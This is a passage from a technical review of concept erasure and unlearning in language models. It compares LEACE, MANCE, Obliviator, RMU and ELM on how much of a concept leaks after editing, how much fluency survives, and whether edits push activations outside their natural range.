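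The stronger rival is Obliviator, presented in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026). It measures statistical dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which compares two variables through a wide family of nonlinear functions. With a suitable family, the measure is zero only if the variables are independent, in which case no probe could predict one from the other. Obliviator trains a network to lower the dependence between its output and the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original activations. It then re-expresses the output using functions that are uncorrelated with the concept but correlated with the information worth keeping, and repeats both steps.

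Obliviator can also use labels for a task that the erasure should preserve. Akbari and colleagues found that these labels helped most in the final stages, when the remaining traces of the concept are most entangled with the task. They report reducing gender prediction from BERT's representations of biographies to chance, while the best earlier method left it 8 to 14 points above chance.

Its output is a new set of features, not an edited activation in the original coordinates. A classifier can be trained on these features, but the later layers of a language model could not use them without retraining. MANCE keeps the original coordinates, an advantage that none of the comparisons below measure.

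### Leakage under a limit on damage

The comparison covers 119 settings. The 39 text settings combine 13 models, from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, with three concepts, and use activations from each model's middle layer. Each concept comes with a control task that erasure should leave intact:

- gender in short biographies, with the person's profession as the control;
- the safety of a model's answer, with its helpfulness as the control;
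- sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them), with answer preference as the control.

Each setting uses 12,000 examples, including 2,400 for testing. The 80 image settings use CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a shared space, to erase 40 attributes from photographs of faces. Each attribute appears twice, once with the five attributes most correlated with it as controls and once with the five least correlated.

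After each edit, Avitan and colleagues train a fresh nonlinear probe for the concept and record its leakage, along with the accuracy lost on the control task. For each method, they report the round with the least leakage among those that keep this loss under a set limit. They therefore compare erasure at a fixed limit on damage, while the hypothesis concerns damage at equal erasure, but a method with a better trade-off throughout would do better on either comparison.

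The table gives text results for two of the four limits. "Within limit" counts the settings, out of 39, in which the method has at least one edit under the limit. "At chance" counts those in which it brings leakage within half a percentage point of zero. Mean leakage, in percentage points, is averaged over only the settings within the limit.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | Within limit | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | Within limit | At chance |
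|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 5 | 18.6 | 39 | 5 |
| LEACE + covariance matching | 9.6 | 30 | 12 | 8.9 | 38 | 16 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 7 | 13.7 | 39 | 8 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 37 | 4 | 9.4 | 38 | 4 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 13 | 4.0 | 39 | 13 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 | 13 | 1.8 | 39 | 24 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 38 | 23 | 0.7 | 39 | 29 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 19 | 0.0 | 38 | 34 |

LEACE guards only against linear probes, and its 18.3 points show that a great deal of these concepts survives in nonlinear form.

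Each method's average leakage covers only the settings where it stays within the limit, so failing on the hardest settings can make a method's leakage look lower. At the 1-point limit, the average for MANCE++ covers 33 settings, while Obliviator's covers all 39. The two averages would be equal if MANCE++ left about 19 points of leakage in each of the six missing settings, which is plausible because LEACE leaves about 20 on average for gender. MANCE+ is the safer choice under this limit because it has slightly lower leakage than MANCE++ and meets the limit in five more settings. At the 3-point limit, MANCE++ misses only two settings, and its average would stay below Obliviator's however much leakage those two had.

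The paper is inconsistent about Obliviator's coverage. The table above follows one of its results tables, in which Obliviator keeps all 39 settings within the 1-point limit and brings 13 of them to chance. In another, it has zero leakage but keeps only 13 settings within the limit, apparently because only the settings at chance were counted. An appendix with results for each setting supports the count of 39, because it lists results within the limit for settings where Obliviator did badly, such as 24.6 points of leakage for gender in Mistral-7B. Avitan and colleagues say Obliviator's low leakage is an artefact of the few settings it reaches. If the appendix is right, that criticism is wrong, though MANCE++ still has lower leakage.

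Most of Obliviator's remaining leakage comes from gender, which is closely tied to profession in the biographies. With a 5-point limit, MANCE++ brought gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, and Obliviator did so in none. The difference in safety is smaller than the difference in these counts, because several of Obliviator's results are about 0.8 points below the majority-class guess, just outside the half-point band that counts as chance.

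Avitan and colleagues also ran MANCE on activations that other methods had already edited. At the 1-point limit, adding MANCE cut leakage from 15.2 to 1.8 points for INLP and from 11.5 to 1.6 points for IGBP, without reducing the number of settings within the limit.

The image results are more mixed. With the least correlated controls and a 3-point limit, MANCE++ kept all 40 attributes within the limit and brought 39 to chance, more than any other method. With the most correlated controls and a 1-point limit, it kept only 19 within the limit and brought 15 to chance, while INLP kept all 40 within the limit and brought 26 to chance. But many of those 26 are easy. Baldness, for example, is so rare that a probe can hardly improve on always guessing "not bald", and almost every method scores zero on it.

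The attribute "male" is a harder case because its controls include lipstick and heavy make-up. After MANCE++, the probe still beat the majority guess by 37.3 points, even with a 5-point limit, and LEACE left the same margin. Whether a face wears lipstick strongly predicts its sex label in the dataset, so an edit that preserves information about lipstick cannot fully hide sex, however the edit's geometry is constrained.

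### Zeros that may not mean erasure

Some of the zero leakage scores probably understate the real leakage. The probe that measures leakage has 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, while the probe inside MANCE has 512 hidden units and trains for 800. If the measuring probe fails to learn, it predicts the majority class every time, and the measured leakage is exactly zero.

At least once, a probe seems to have missed information that remained after erasure. For gender in Gemma-3-12B, the probe scored 53.9 per cent after LEACE, exactly the majority-class rate, but 60.6 per cent after LEACE and covariance matching. The gap is too large for chance, since the standard error of such an accuracy on 2,400 texts is about one point. Covariance matching only deletes directions from LEACE's output, so it cannot add information about gender. That information must have been there after LEACE.

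The way Avitan and colleagues choose which results to report adds to the problem. For each limit, they report the round in which test-set leakage is closest to zero. This gives MANCE 60 rounds in which a probe might fail to learn, compared with one for LEACE. Akbari and colleagues used a stricter measure, the highest accuracy among several kinds of nonlinear probe. The gap between MANCE++ and LEACE is too large and consistent for failed probes to explain all of it, but the claim that MANCE++ reaches chance in 34 of 39 settings needs to be tested with stronger probes.

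### Whether the manifold explains the gain

MANCE differs from earlier erasers in several ways, so its results alone do not show that the manifold matters. To test the manifold constraint separately, Avitan and colleagues built AmbCE++, which starts with the same two linear edits and uses the same kind of probe but follows the full gradient instead of projecting it into the tangent space. At the 1-point limit, AmbCE++ kept only 20 of the 39 settings within the limit and left an average of 5.7 points of leakage in them. At the 5-point limit, it left an average of 10.0 points in 32 settings. The average rose because it included harder settings, since a looser limit cannot make any one setting worse. They conclude that MANCE's improvement comes from the manifold constraint.

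However, AmbCE++ also drops the cap on each activation's step. It uses the same multiplier for every activation, λ = 29.31, which is the average used by MANCE++. This does not match the distances that activations move, because MANCE sets λ separately for each activation so that each one moves a tenth of its own neighbourhood radius. According to an appendix to the paper, this is necessary because a fixed λ, like the one in AmbCE++, moves activations much farther in a large model than in a small one.

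Fixed steps of this size may also be unstable. If AmbCE++ uses the same update formula as MANCE, one step changes a coordinate of 1 along û to about −28, and a second step in the same direction changes it to about 800. MANCE's cap prevents this growth.

The detailed results fit this suspicion. For sycophancy in Mistral-7B, LEACE and covariance matching together reduced measured leakage to zero. AmbCE++ starts with those two edits, yet it left 36.9 points of leakage. Its later steps depend only on the activation and a probe fitted beforehand, so they cannot restore information that the activation has lost. Either the zero came from another failed probe, or the two runs differed in some other way. If the probe failed, the large steps in AmbCE++ may have amplified a weak sycophancy signal enough for the next probe to detect it. AmbCE++ would then be a poor stand-in for the best unconstrained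 edit.

A better comparison would move each activation as far as MANCE does and change only the direction. One version could follow the full gradient, and another could project the gradient onto a random subspace with as many dimensions as the tangent space. A third could weight the gradient by the whole dataset's variance in each direction, as LEACE in effect does, and ignore the activation's neighbours. If the third version did as well as MANCE, the benefit would come from favouring high-variance directions, not from the local shape of the manifold.

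The paper's measurements of intrinsic dimension also fit the hypothesis badly. Avitan and colleagues expect the advantage of staying on the manifold to shrink as its dimension approaches that of the whole space. They estimated 34 to 53 dimensions for the sycophancy texts and 365 to 461 for the biographies, so the constraint should matter most for sycophancy. But the two linear edits already appeared to remove sycophancy, and MANCE++ had its largest advantage on gender. This is not a clean test, because the concepts differ in other ways, especially in how closely each is tied to its control task.

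Avitan and colleagues compared the overall concept direction with the concept directions around individual activations. The average angle between them was 77 to 83 degrees for sycophancy and 52 to 56 degrees for gender. An angle near 90 degrees means that the overall direction is almost unrelated to the local one, which is an argument for editing each activation separately. However, noisy estimates of the local directions would also produce large angles, and Avitan and colleagues caution that the angles do not measure curvature directly.

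Neither the main results nor the appendices report the distance between edited activations and natural ones, which would be the most direct evidence. They also contain no text generated by an edited model, because the experiments only apply probes to edited activations and never pass them to the later layers. Probes are a reasonable test of the hypothesis, which concerns the information in an activation, but they cannot show whether MANCE prevents broken text. The later layers may handle an edited activation badly even when profession is still easy to predict from it.

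### Sparse neighbourhoods and cost

Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that control tasks detect damage only to the concepts chosen for testing. Each text setting includes only one such concept. They also acknowledge that their estimate of the manifold is less accurate where natural activations are sparse or the manifold curves sharply.

Sparse data could be a problem even in Avitan and colleagues' own experiments. Estimating a tangent space with 400 dimensions takes more than 400 neighbours. If the estimates for the biographies hold across models, that is more than one in 18 of the 7,200 training activations, which is too large a share to be local. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports the same difficulty for steering, where neighbourhoods in high-dimensional data are very hard to define without an enormous amount of it. It uses a global method, kernel principal component analysis, to fit one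 curved surface to all the activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), also about steering, fits a smooth curve through the average activations of related concepts such as the days of the week. Avitan and colleagues suggest that more global estimates would improve erasure.

MANCE is also slow. Erasing gender in a model with 1.5 billion parameters took 475 seconds with MANCE++ on one Nvidia B200 processor, compared with 24 seconds for Obliviator and under 4 for LEACE. Singular value decompositions account for about half of MANCE++'s time. Most of the rest is due to an implementation that moves data between processors and could be several times faster.

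For a fixed dataset, this computation is done only once. During text generation, however, every new token produces a new activation to edit. LEACE does this with one matrix multiplication, whereas MANCE has to find the activation's neighbours among the stored activations and fit a tangent space, repeating this for up to 60 rounds before the model can compute its next layer.

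## The case that unnatural activations are often harmless

The extra computation in MANCE is worthwhile only if unnatural activations do harm. Grant and colleagues argue that many are harmless, because an activation outside the natural region causes trouble only if later layers respond to the difference. Their evidence comes from interpretability experiments that swap, add or rebuild parts of an activation. None of these edits is erasure, so the results may not apply to an erased model.

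### How ordinary edits leave the natural region

Researchers often test what one coordinate of an activation does by copying its value from one prompt's activation into another's. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the first entry of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent farther than the edge. No natural activation has both of these values at once, although each value occurs naturally on its own.

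Grant and colleagues prove that most other shapes have the same problem. If no swap can leave a region, the region must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take, because copying in one value at a time can build any of them. A convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) with this property must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Activations with correlated entries do not fill such a box.

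Directional ablation sets a coordinate to zero instead of copying a value. This is safe in the disc, because setting the first entry of any point to zero only brings it nearer the centre. It can still produce unnatural activations when entries are correlated. If natural activations fill a thin ellipse along the line through (0, 0) and (5, 5), zeroing the first entry of (5, 5) gives (0, 5), which is far outside the ellipse. LEACE would hardly move (5, 5) if the first axis were the concept direction, because the second entry closely predicts the first.

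Grant and colleagues looked for divergence from natural activations under three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations, so it is a form of steering.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features. The rebuilt activation then takes the place of the original.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of activation space that gathers one variable of a task into a few coordinates, then swaps those coordinates between prompts.

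They ran the first two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DAS on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. They measured the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance needed to move one set of points onto another. For the sets {0, 2} and {1, 5}, the shortest way is to move 0 to 1 and 2 to 5, so the distance is (1 + 3)/2 = 2. They then subtracted a baseline from each result, the distance between the original activations and the natural ones that the edit should imitate.

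Activations diverged under all three methods, even mean-difference patching, which moves activations along a single direction and produces the intended behaviour with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues report the three distances only in a chart. Their size is also hard to interpret, because the measure grows with the length of the activations, which differs between layers and models.

### Changes that later layers ignore

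In a conference talk, Grant and colleagues give the example of a layer that multiplies the activation by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2). Adding (1, 1) to the activation leaves the output unchanged, because 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 2 = 0. Adding (1000, 1000) would too, though the activation would then be far from any natural one.

The paper extends this idea to the behavioural null-space. If ψ is the computation that follows the edit and X is a set of natural activations, the behavioural null-space contains every change v for which

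ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for all x in X

A change to an activation can also be harmless because a nonlinear step cancels it. Many networks contain a step called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. If an entry is always negative just before that step, making it more negative has no effect.

Divergence from natural activations can be harmless even along coordinates that the later layers use. Suppose that two entries of an activation vector rise and fall together, so that natural activations include (1, 1) and (5, 5), and that the later layers respond only to the sign of the second entry. Copying the second entry of (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because both values of the second entry are positive. A constraint that kept activations on the manifold would rule out this edit for no benefit.

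Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. In the talk, Grant and colleagues distinguish finding "a computational pathway that does X" from finding "the" pathway. An edit that produces X by an unnatural route is evidence for the first claim but not the second. Erasure needs a different standard, because an erasing edit should change behaviour that depends on the concept. The edit should therefore lie in the behavioural null-space for inputs unrelated to the concept, but not for every input.

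### Hidden pathways and dormant changes

Grant and colleagues describe two ways in which an unnatural activation can do harm. The first involves a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations of a given kind but affects the output after an edit. They illustrate it with a small network of three units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the activation's four entries and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise:

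unit 1: 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5

unit 2: x₂ − 0.5

unit 3: x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the scores before any edit, after adding δ to steer class B towards class A, and after directional ablation along δ. Grant and colleagues work through the steering case, and the ablation scores come from applying the ablation formula to the same network.

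| Activation | Class | No edit | Steering | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | A | 0.25 | – | 0.08 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | A | 0.50 | – | 0.17 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | B | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Steering makes the network classify both class B activations as class A, as intended. But in the first case, the whole score of 0.50 comes from unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations. The network normally uses units 1 and 2 to detect class A, so it produces the expected output for the wrong reason.

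As a check, Grant and colleagues move the steered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. The score falls to zero, which they take to confirm that the effect came from the divergence. However, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two class A activations, and the network assigns it to class B. An average of natural activations can therefore be unnatural itself, which makes it an unreliable reference point.

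Ablation cannot switch on unit 3, because it removes the only part of that unit's input that varies, but it does switch on unit 1 for the last activation, which the network then misclassifies as class A. Erasure may therefore cause a different error from steering without activating the hidden pathway that steering activates. After ablation, the two classes have the same average, so the concept is linearly guarded, yet the network still classifies three of the four activations correctly.

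The second kind of harm is a dormant change, which has no visible effect in some contexts but alters the output in others. Grant and colleagues add a class C and a number v that represents the context. The class scores become

A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

B: 0.25

C: unit 3 + v − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B. For the first class B activation, steering sets unit 3 to 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5. The network outputs A, as intended, until v exceeds 0.75, when it switches to C. Without the edit, C would win only if v exceeded 1.25. A researcher who tested only low values of v would miss this problem.

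Erasure can also change the output by removing one of two entries that normally cancel. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the output is x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄, and the first two entries cancel because they are always equal in natural activations. The example swaps the second entry between activations, but erasing it has a similar effect. Setting it to zero in (3, 3, −1, −1) changes the output from −1 to 2. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.

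### Training an edit to imitate natural activations

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty, the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, to the training of DAS. After a successful swap, the edited activation should hold known values of the task's variables, such as a new value for one and the old value for another. The researcher finds natural activations with exactly those values and uses one of them, or their average, as a target h. For an edited activation x′, the loss is

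½‖x′ − h‖² − ½cos(x′, h)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss falls as x′ approaches h in position and direction. A weight ε balances it against the usual goal of DAS, which is that each swap should produce the expected output.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without making the swaps less accurate. Grant and colleagues again show this in a chart without stating the distances. The loss changes only the rotation that DAS learns, not the model, so some of the original divergence must have been unnecessary for the swaps to work.

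In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with a version of the CL loss alone gave a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and both were over 99 per cent accurate. When rotations were trained on one group of classes and tested on another, each extra 0.01 of distance went with a fall of about 0.34 percentage points in accuracy on the new classes. Over 30 training runs, distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in that accuracy. This is direct evidence that divergence can predict failure, but it comes from a small classifier on artificial data.

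Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive. Applying the loss to erasure would also require natural activations that lack the concept but are otherwise the same. Rewriting a biography with neutral pronouns could supply these for gender, but it is much less clear what text could supply them for knowledge of the Harry Potter novels.

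### Deletion and spoofing

Choosing a better replacement for whatever the edit removes can also limit harm. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) study edits that replace the output of one component of a network. They distinguish deletion, which removes information about the input that later layers needed, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or conflict with the rest of the activation and make their computation incoherent.

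For example, suppose a network has two possible inputs, with correct answers A and B, and relies on one component to tell them apart. If an edit deletes the component's information and the network handles the loss sensibly, it gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent. If the edit instead replaces the component's value on the first input with its value on the second, the network answers B with certainty when the correct answer is A. The second outcome is much worse, even though the activation may be natural.

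Li and Janson also argue that unnaturalness is too broad a criterion for damage. The other neurons in a layer usually almost determine any one neuron's value, so changing a single component nearly always creates a combination that never occurred in training. If later layers respond to the old and new values in the same way, the edit has not spoofed anything. Keeping activations on the manifold is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding this kind of damage.

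The usual replacements are zero, the component's mean over a dataset, and its value on another input chosen at random (resampling). All three remove the component's information about the current input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that zero also deletes information that is the same for every input, whereas the mean and resampled values preserve it. In one of their toy models, a connection matters only because it transmits each token's position. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but resampling has no effect because the positions are the same in every input. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) note in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zeroing a component amounts to removing it, while using its mean replaces it with a constant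 vector.

Li and Janson's method, optimal ablation, uses whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of D(M(x), M(x; a)) over inputs x

Here M(x) is the original model's probabilities for the next token, M(x; a) is the probabilities when the component is set to a, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. No replacement that ignores the input does less expected damage than a*. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over constants, and the best constant does at least as well as that average. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

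They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated every feed-forward block and every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) one at a time, 156 components in total. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's value with its value on the same prompt with different names. The last column shows the damage from the optimal constant as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component.

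| Replacement | Average damage | Damage from optimal constant, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% |

The optimal constant contains no information about the current input, so Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from zero, mean and resampled values to spoofing. By this measure, for the median component, spoofing causes about two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation. The zero-ablation figure is probably too high, because some of the extra damage may come from deleting the constant information that Miller and colleagues describe. Li and Janson acknowledge that a fitted constant might activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, which would hide some of the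 damage from deletion.

They found a similar pattern when they ablated many connections at once. With 1,000 connections left intact, ablating with the optimal constant did 62 per cent less damage than ablating with the mean and 88 per cent less than resampling, using the best set of connections they found for each method.

The same idea could improve erasure. Instead of setting an activation's component along u to zero or to its average, an optimal version of directional ablation would set it to a fitted constant:

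x′ = x − (u·x)u + a*u

where a* is a single number. The constant shifts all class averages equally, so it does not affect linear guardedness. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the later layers are linear and the damage is a squared distance, and they observe that *LEACE* relies on a similar presumption of linearity. In a nonlinear network, the smallest change to an activation need not cause the smallest change to the output. They list directions among the components that their method can ablate, but their experiments do not include concept erasure, so the size of any benefit there is unknown.

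### Which inputs count

These judgements of harmlessness all depend on a particular set of inputs. Grant and colleagues propose a test that makes this dependence explicit. They fit a flat surface through the natural activations nearest to the edited one and find v, the part of the edited activation that lies off the surface. They then add v to each activation in an evaluation set and class v as harmless if the output never changes by more than a small tolerance. They warn that this test can miss dormant changes, which affect the output only on inputs outside the evaluation set.

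A researcher making a claim about one task can choose an evaluation set that matches it, but a model released after erasure has to handle whatever its users type. Suppose an edit causes no faults on 10,000 randomly chosen prompts. At 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent, or 300 faults per million prompts. This bound holds only if users' prompts resemble the tested ones.

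Averages can also hide failures. Earlier research attributed GPT-2 small's ability to complete the sentences about Mary and John to a particular set of components. In the original test, which ablated everything else, these components recovered 87 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues re-examined them and found that the figure varied greatly between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Changing the ablation method also changed the results substantially.

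The two kinds of harm matter in different settings. A hidden pathway that produces the expected output misleads a researcher studying how the model works, but it makes no difference to a user. A dormant change may be irrelevant to a narrow research claim, yet it could produce broken text once the model is released.

Grant and colleagues accept much of this objection. They say ruling out dormant changes would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless. Still, they think a large enough set of test interventions is sufficient for many projects, and they recommend reporting any divergence and testing the edit in varied contexts. This approach is reasonable for research, but it leaves the deployment problem largely unsolved.

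Li and Janson argue that a model is unlikely to contain many dormant mechanisms that could also perform a complex task it already does, because such redundancy would waste capacity. But this argument applies only to mechanisms that do the task well. It does not make accidental responses that produce broken text any less likely, because those need no spare capacity.

Training could make a replacement value safer. Some networks are trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero, so the later layers learn to treat zero as an absence of information from that component. Li and Janson advise against retraining a model this way to interpret it, because retraining changes the model under study and encourages it to spread the same computation over many components. The first objection matters little when the goal is to erase a concept before release, since the developer wants to change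 the model anyway.

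## The case for changing the weights rather than the activations

LEACE and MANCE leave a model's weights unchanged and aim to edit the activations in a way those weights can still process normally. A developer can instead retrain the weights so that the model handles the erased state normally. Gandikota et al. (NeurIPS 2025) make the most explicit case for this. They argue that most methods specify a technical operation, such as randomizing activations, but not what the model should write afterwards. Their target is coherent text that the model itself would not classify as showing knowledge of the concept.

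Changing the weights can still produce unnatural activations. One standard method for removing hazardous knowledge retrains a model specifically to produce them.

### Training activations towards a random vector

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues published 4,157 four-option questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and trained models to forget such knowledge. They ran a model on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a hazardous subject, and subtracted the expert activation from the novice activation. They then built steering into the weights by retraining the model so that its activations on hazardous text moved along the difference.

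Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which later papers credit to the same work, replaces the novice direction with a random one. It minimizes

average of ‖h(x_forget) − cu‖² + α × average of ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the activation of the original model at that layer, u is a fixed random unit vector, and c and α are constants. The first term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards one point, cu. The second holds the activations on ordinary text where they were. RMU does not remove a concept direction, so it is closer to steering than to linear erasure.

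*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why this produces nonsense. If training succeeds, every token of a hazardous text has almost the same activation at the chosen layer. Later attention blocks then receive nearly the same vector from every earlier token, so they cannot recover what the text was about. The scores for the next token therefore depend on cu and a small random error, not on the prompt.

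A multiple-choice test does not detect this failure, because a model that cannot tell one question from another scores about 25 per cent, as does a model that never learned the facts. In Zephyr-7B, Dang and colleagues found that RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 28.8 per cent and on the cybersecurity questions from 43.5 to 28.8. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 56.8. They also recorded the highest next-token score at each step while the model answered the WMDP questions, and RMU shifted these scores downwards. This fits their explanation, although the highest score is an imperfect measure of confidence, because probabilities depend on the differences between scores.

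RMU works poorly when activations are already longer than c, which happens in the middle and later layers. Dang and colleagues therefore set the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length (five times in their reported results). This lowered accuracy on the biology questions further, to 23.7 per cent, but it trains the model towards activations five times as long as the natural ones.

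Ordinary fluency tests don't detect the nonsense either. The novice-direction method of Li and colleagues lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MT-Bench, a general conversation test, only from 7.33 to 7.20. They also retrained a larger model, Yi-34B, and attacked it with an automated search for prompts that would extract hazardous answers. It still wrote gibberish after 2,500 search steps, while the original model gave the answers in fewer than 50. They took the gibberish as a sign of resilience, which is reasonable for security, but it also shows how badly the model writes under such prompts.

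RMU remains a common baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compares its method with RMU and still measures forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy, which does not fall below chance even when the model produces gibberish.

### The model as its own classifier

Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), a method from Gandikota and colleagues, also contrasts a novice with an expert, but it uses the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. A language model can act as a classifier if the text before a passage is treated as a label. For example, the model gives a chapter on virology a higher probability after "This text is written by a specialist" than after "This text is written by a novice", and Bayes' rule turns this difference into an estimate of which label fits.

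ELM uses the estimate to define a target distribution for the next token:

P_target(token) ∝ P(token) × [P(token | novice) / P(token | expert)]^η

All three probabilities come from the original model and depend on the preceding text. The exponent η sets the strength of the erasure.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expert prefix changes these to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and the novice prefix changes them to 0.4, 0.45 and 0.15. The novice-to-expert ratios are 0.5, 3 and 3. With η = 1, multiplying the original probabilities by these ratios and rescaling gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The token that an expert would favour loses two-thirds of its probability, and the other two keep their relative odds.

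Training then adjusts the weights to minimize a sum of three terms:

1. The erase term moves the model's predictions on text about the concept towards the target distribution.
2. The retain term keeps its predictions on other text close to those of the original model.
3. The fluency term trains it on continuations that the original model generates from the target distribution.

For the fluency term, Gandikota and colleagues follow each prompt with a sentence that calls the concept harmful and suggests changing the subject. They then train the model only on the text after that sentence.

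ELM trains low-rank adapters, which add a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix they modify. A rank-4 adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 32,768 trainable parameters instead of almost 17 million. Adapters in layers 4 to 7 worked best in Zephyr-7B. Retraining those weights without the low-rank limit erased slightly more, but MMLU accuracy fell to 45.2 per cent, compared with 56.6 per cent with the adapters.

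The published setting, η = 500, is extreme. If we apply the formula literally, a 2 per cent difference between two tokens' ratios changes the odds between them by a factor of about 20,000. The original probabilities, which make the text fluent, then hardly matter. This may be why the erase term alone produces gibberish in small models. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that their probability change may sometimes be too aggressive.

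### Four criteria and the results

Gandikota and colleagues judge an erased model by four criteria:

- Innocence means that the model lacks the target knowledge. They test it with multiple-choice questions and linear probes.
- Specificity means that unrelated abilities survive. They test it with MMLU and MT-Bench.
- Seamlessness means that the model still writes fluent text when a prompt concerns the erased concept.
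- Robustness means that adversarial prompts do not bring the knowledge back.

They measure seamlessness by reverse perplexity. The erased model writes up to 500 tokens in response to each WMDP question, and a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, measures how predictable the text is. A perplexity of 6 means that the second model was on average as uncertain about each token as it would be with six equally likely options. Lower values are supposed to indicate more fluent text.

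The table compares ELM with RMU and RepNoise, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. The biology, cybersecurity and MMLU columns are percentages.

| Model | Method | Biology ↓ | Cybersecurity ↓ | MMLU ↑ | MT-Bench ↑ | Reverse perplexity ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 7.2 | 24.8 |
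| | RepNoise | 29.7 | 37.7 | 53.3 | 6.6 | 25.0 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 67.6 | 44.3 | 59.7 | 3.2 | 10.5 |
| | RMU | 33.5 | 28.7 | 27.1 | 1.0 | 29.9 |
| | RepNoise | 35.3 | 39.6 | 55.0 | 2.1 | 26.7 |
| | ELM | 28.7 | 26.4 | 55.4 | 3.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 7.4 | 3.0 |
| | RepNoise | 59.9 | 44.1 | 60.1 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
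| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama3-70B | None | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

The comparison between RMU and ELM is clearest in Zephyr-7B, where both remove about the same amount of knowledge and do similar damage to general ability, but the model edited with RMU produces much less predictable text about the erased subjects. ELM also lowers accuracy to near the 25 per cent guessing rate in every model, while RMU does not do so in all of them.

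ELM's fluency advantage does not hold in Llama3-8B-Instruct, where its reverse perplexity is more than twice RMU's. However, RMU removed much less knowledge from that model, so it may have disturbed the text less.

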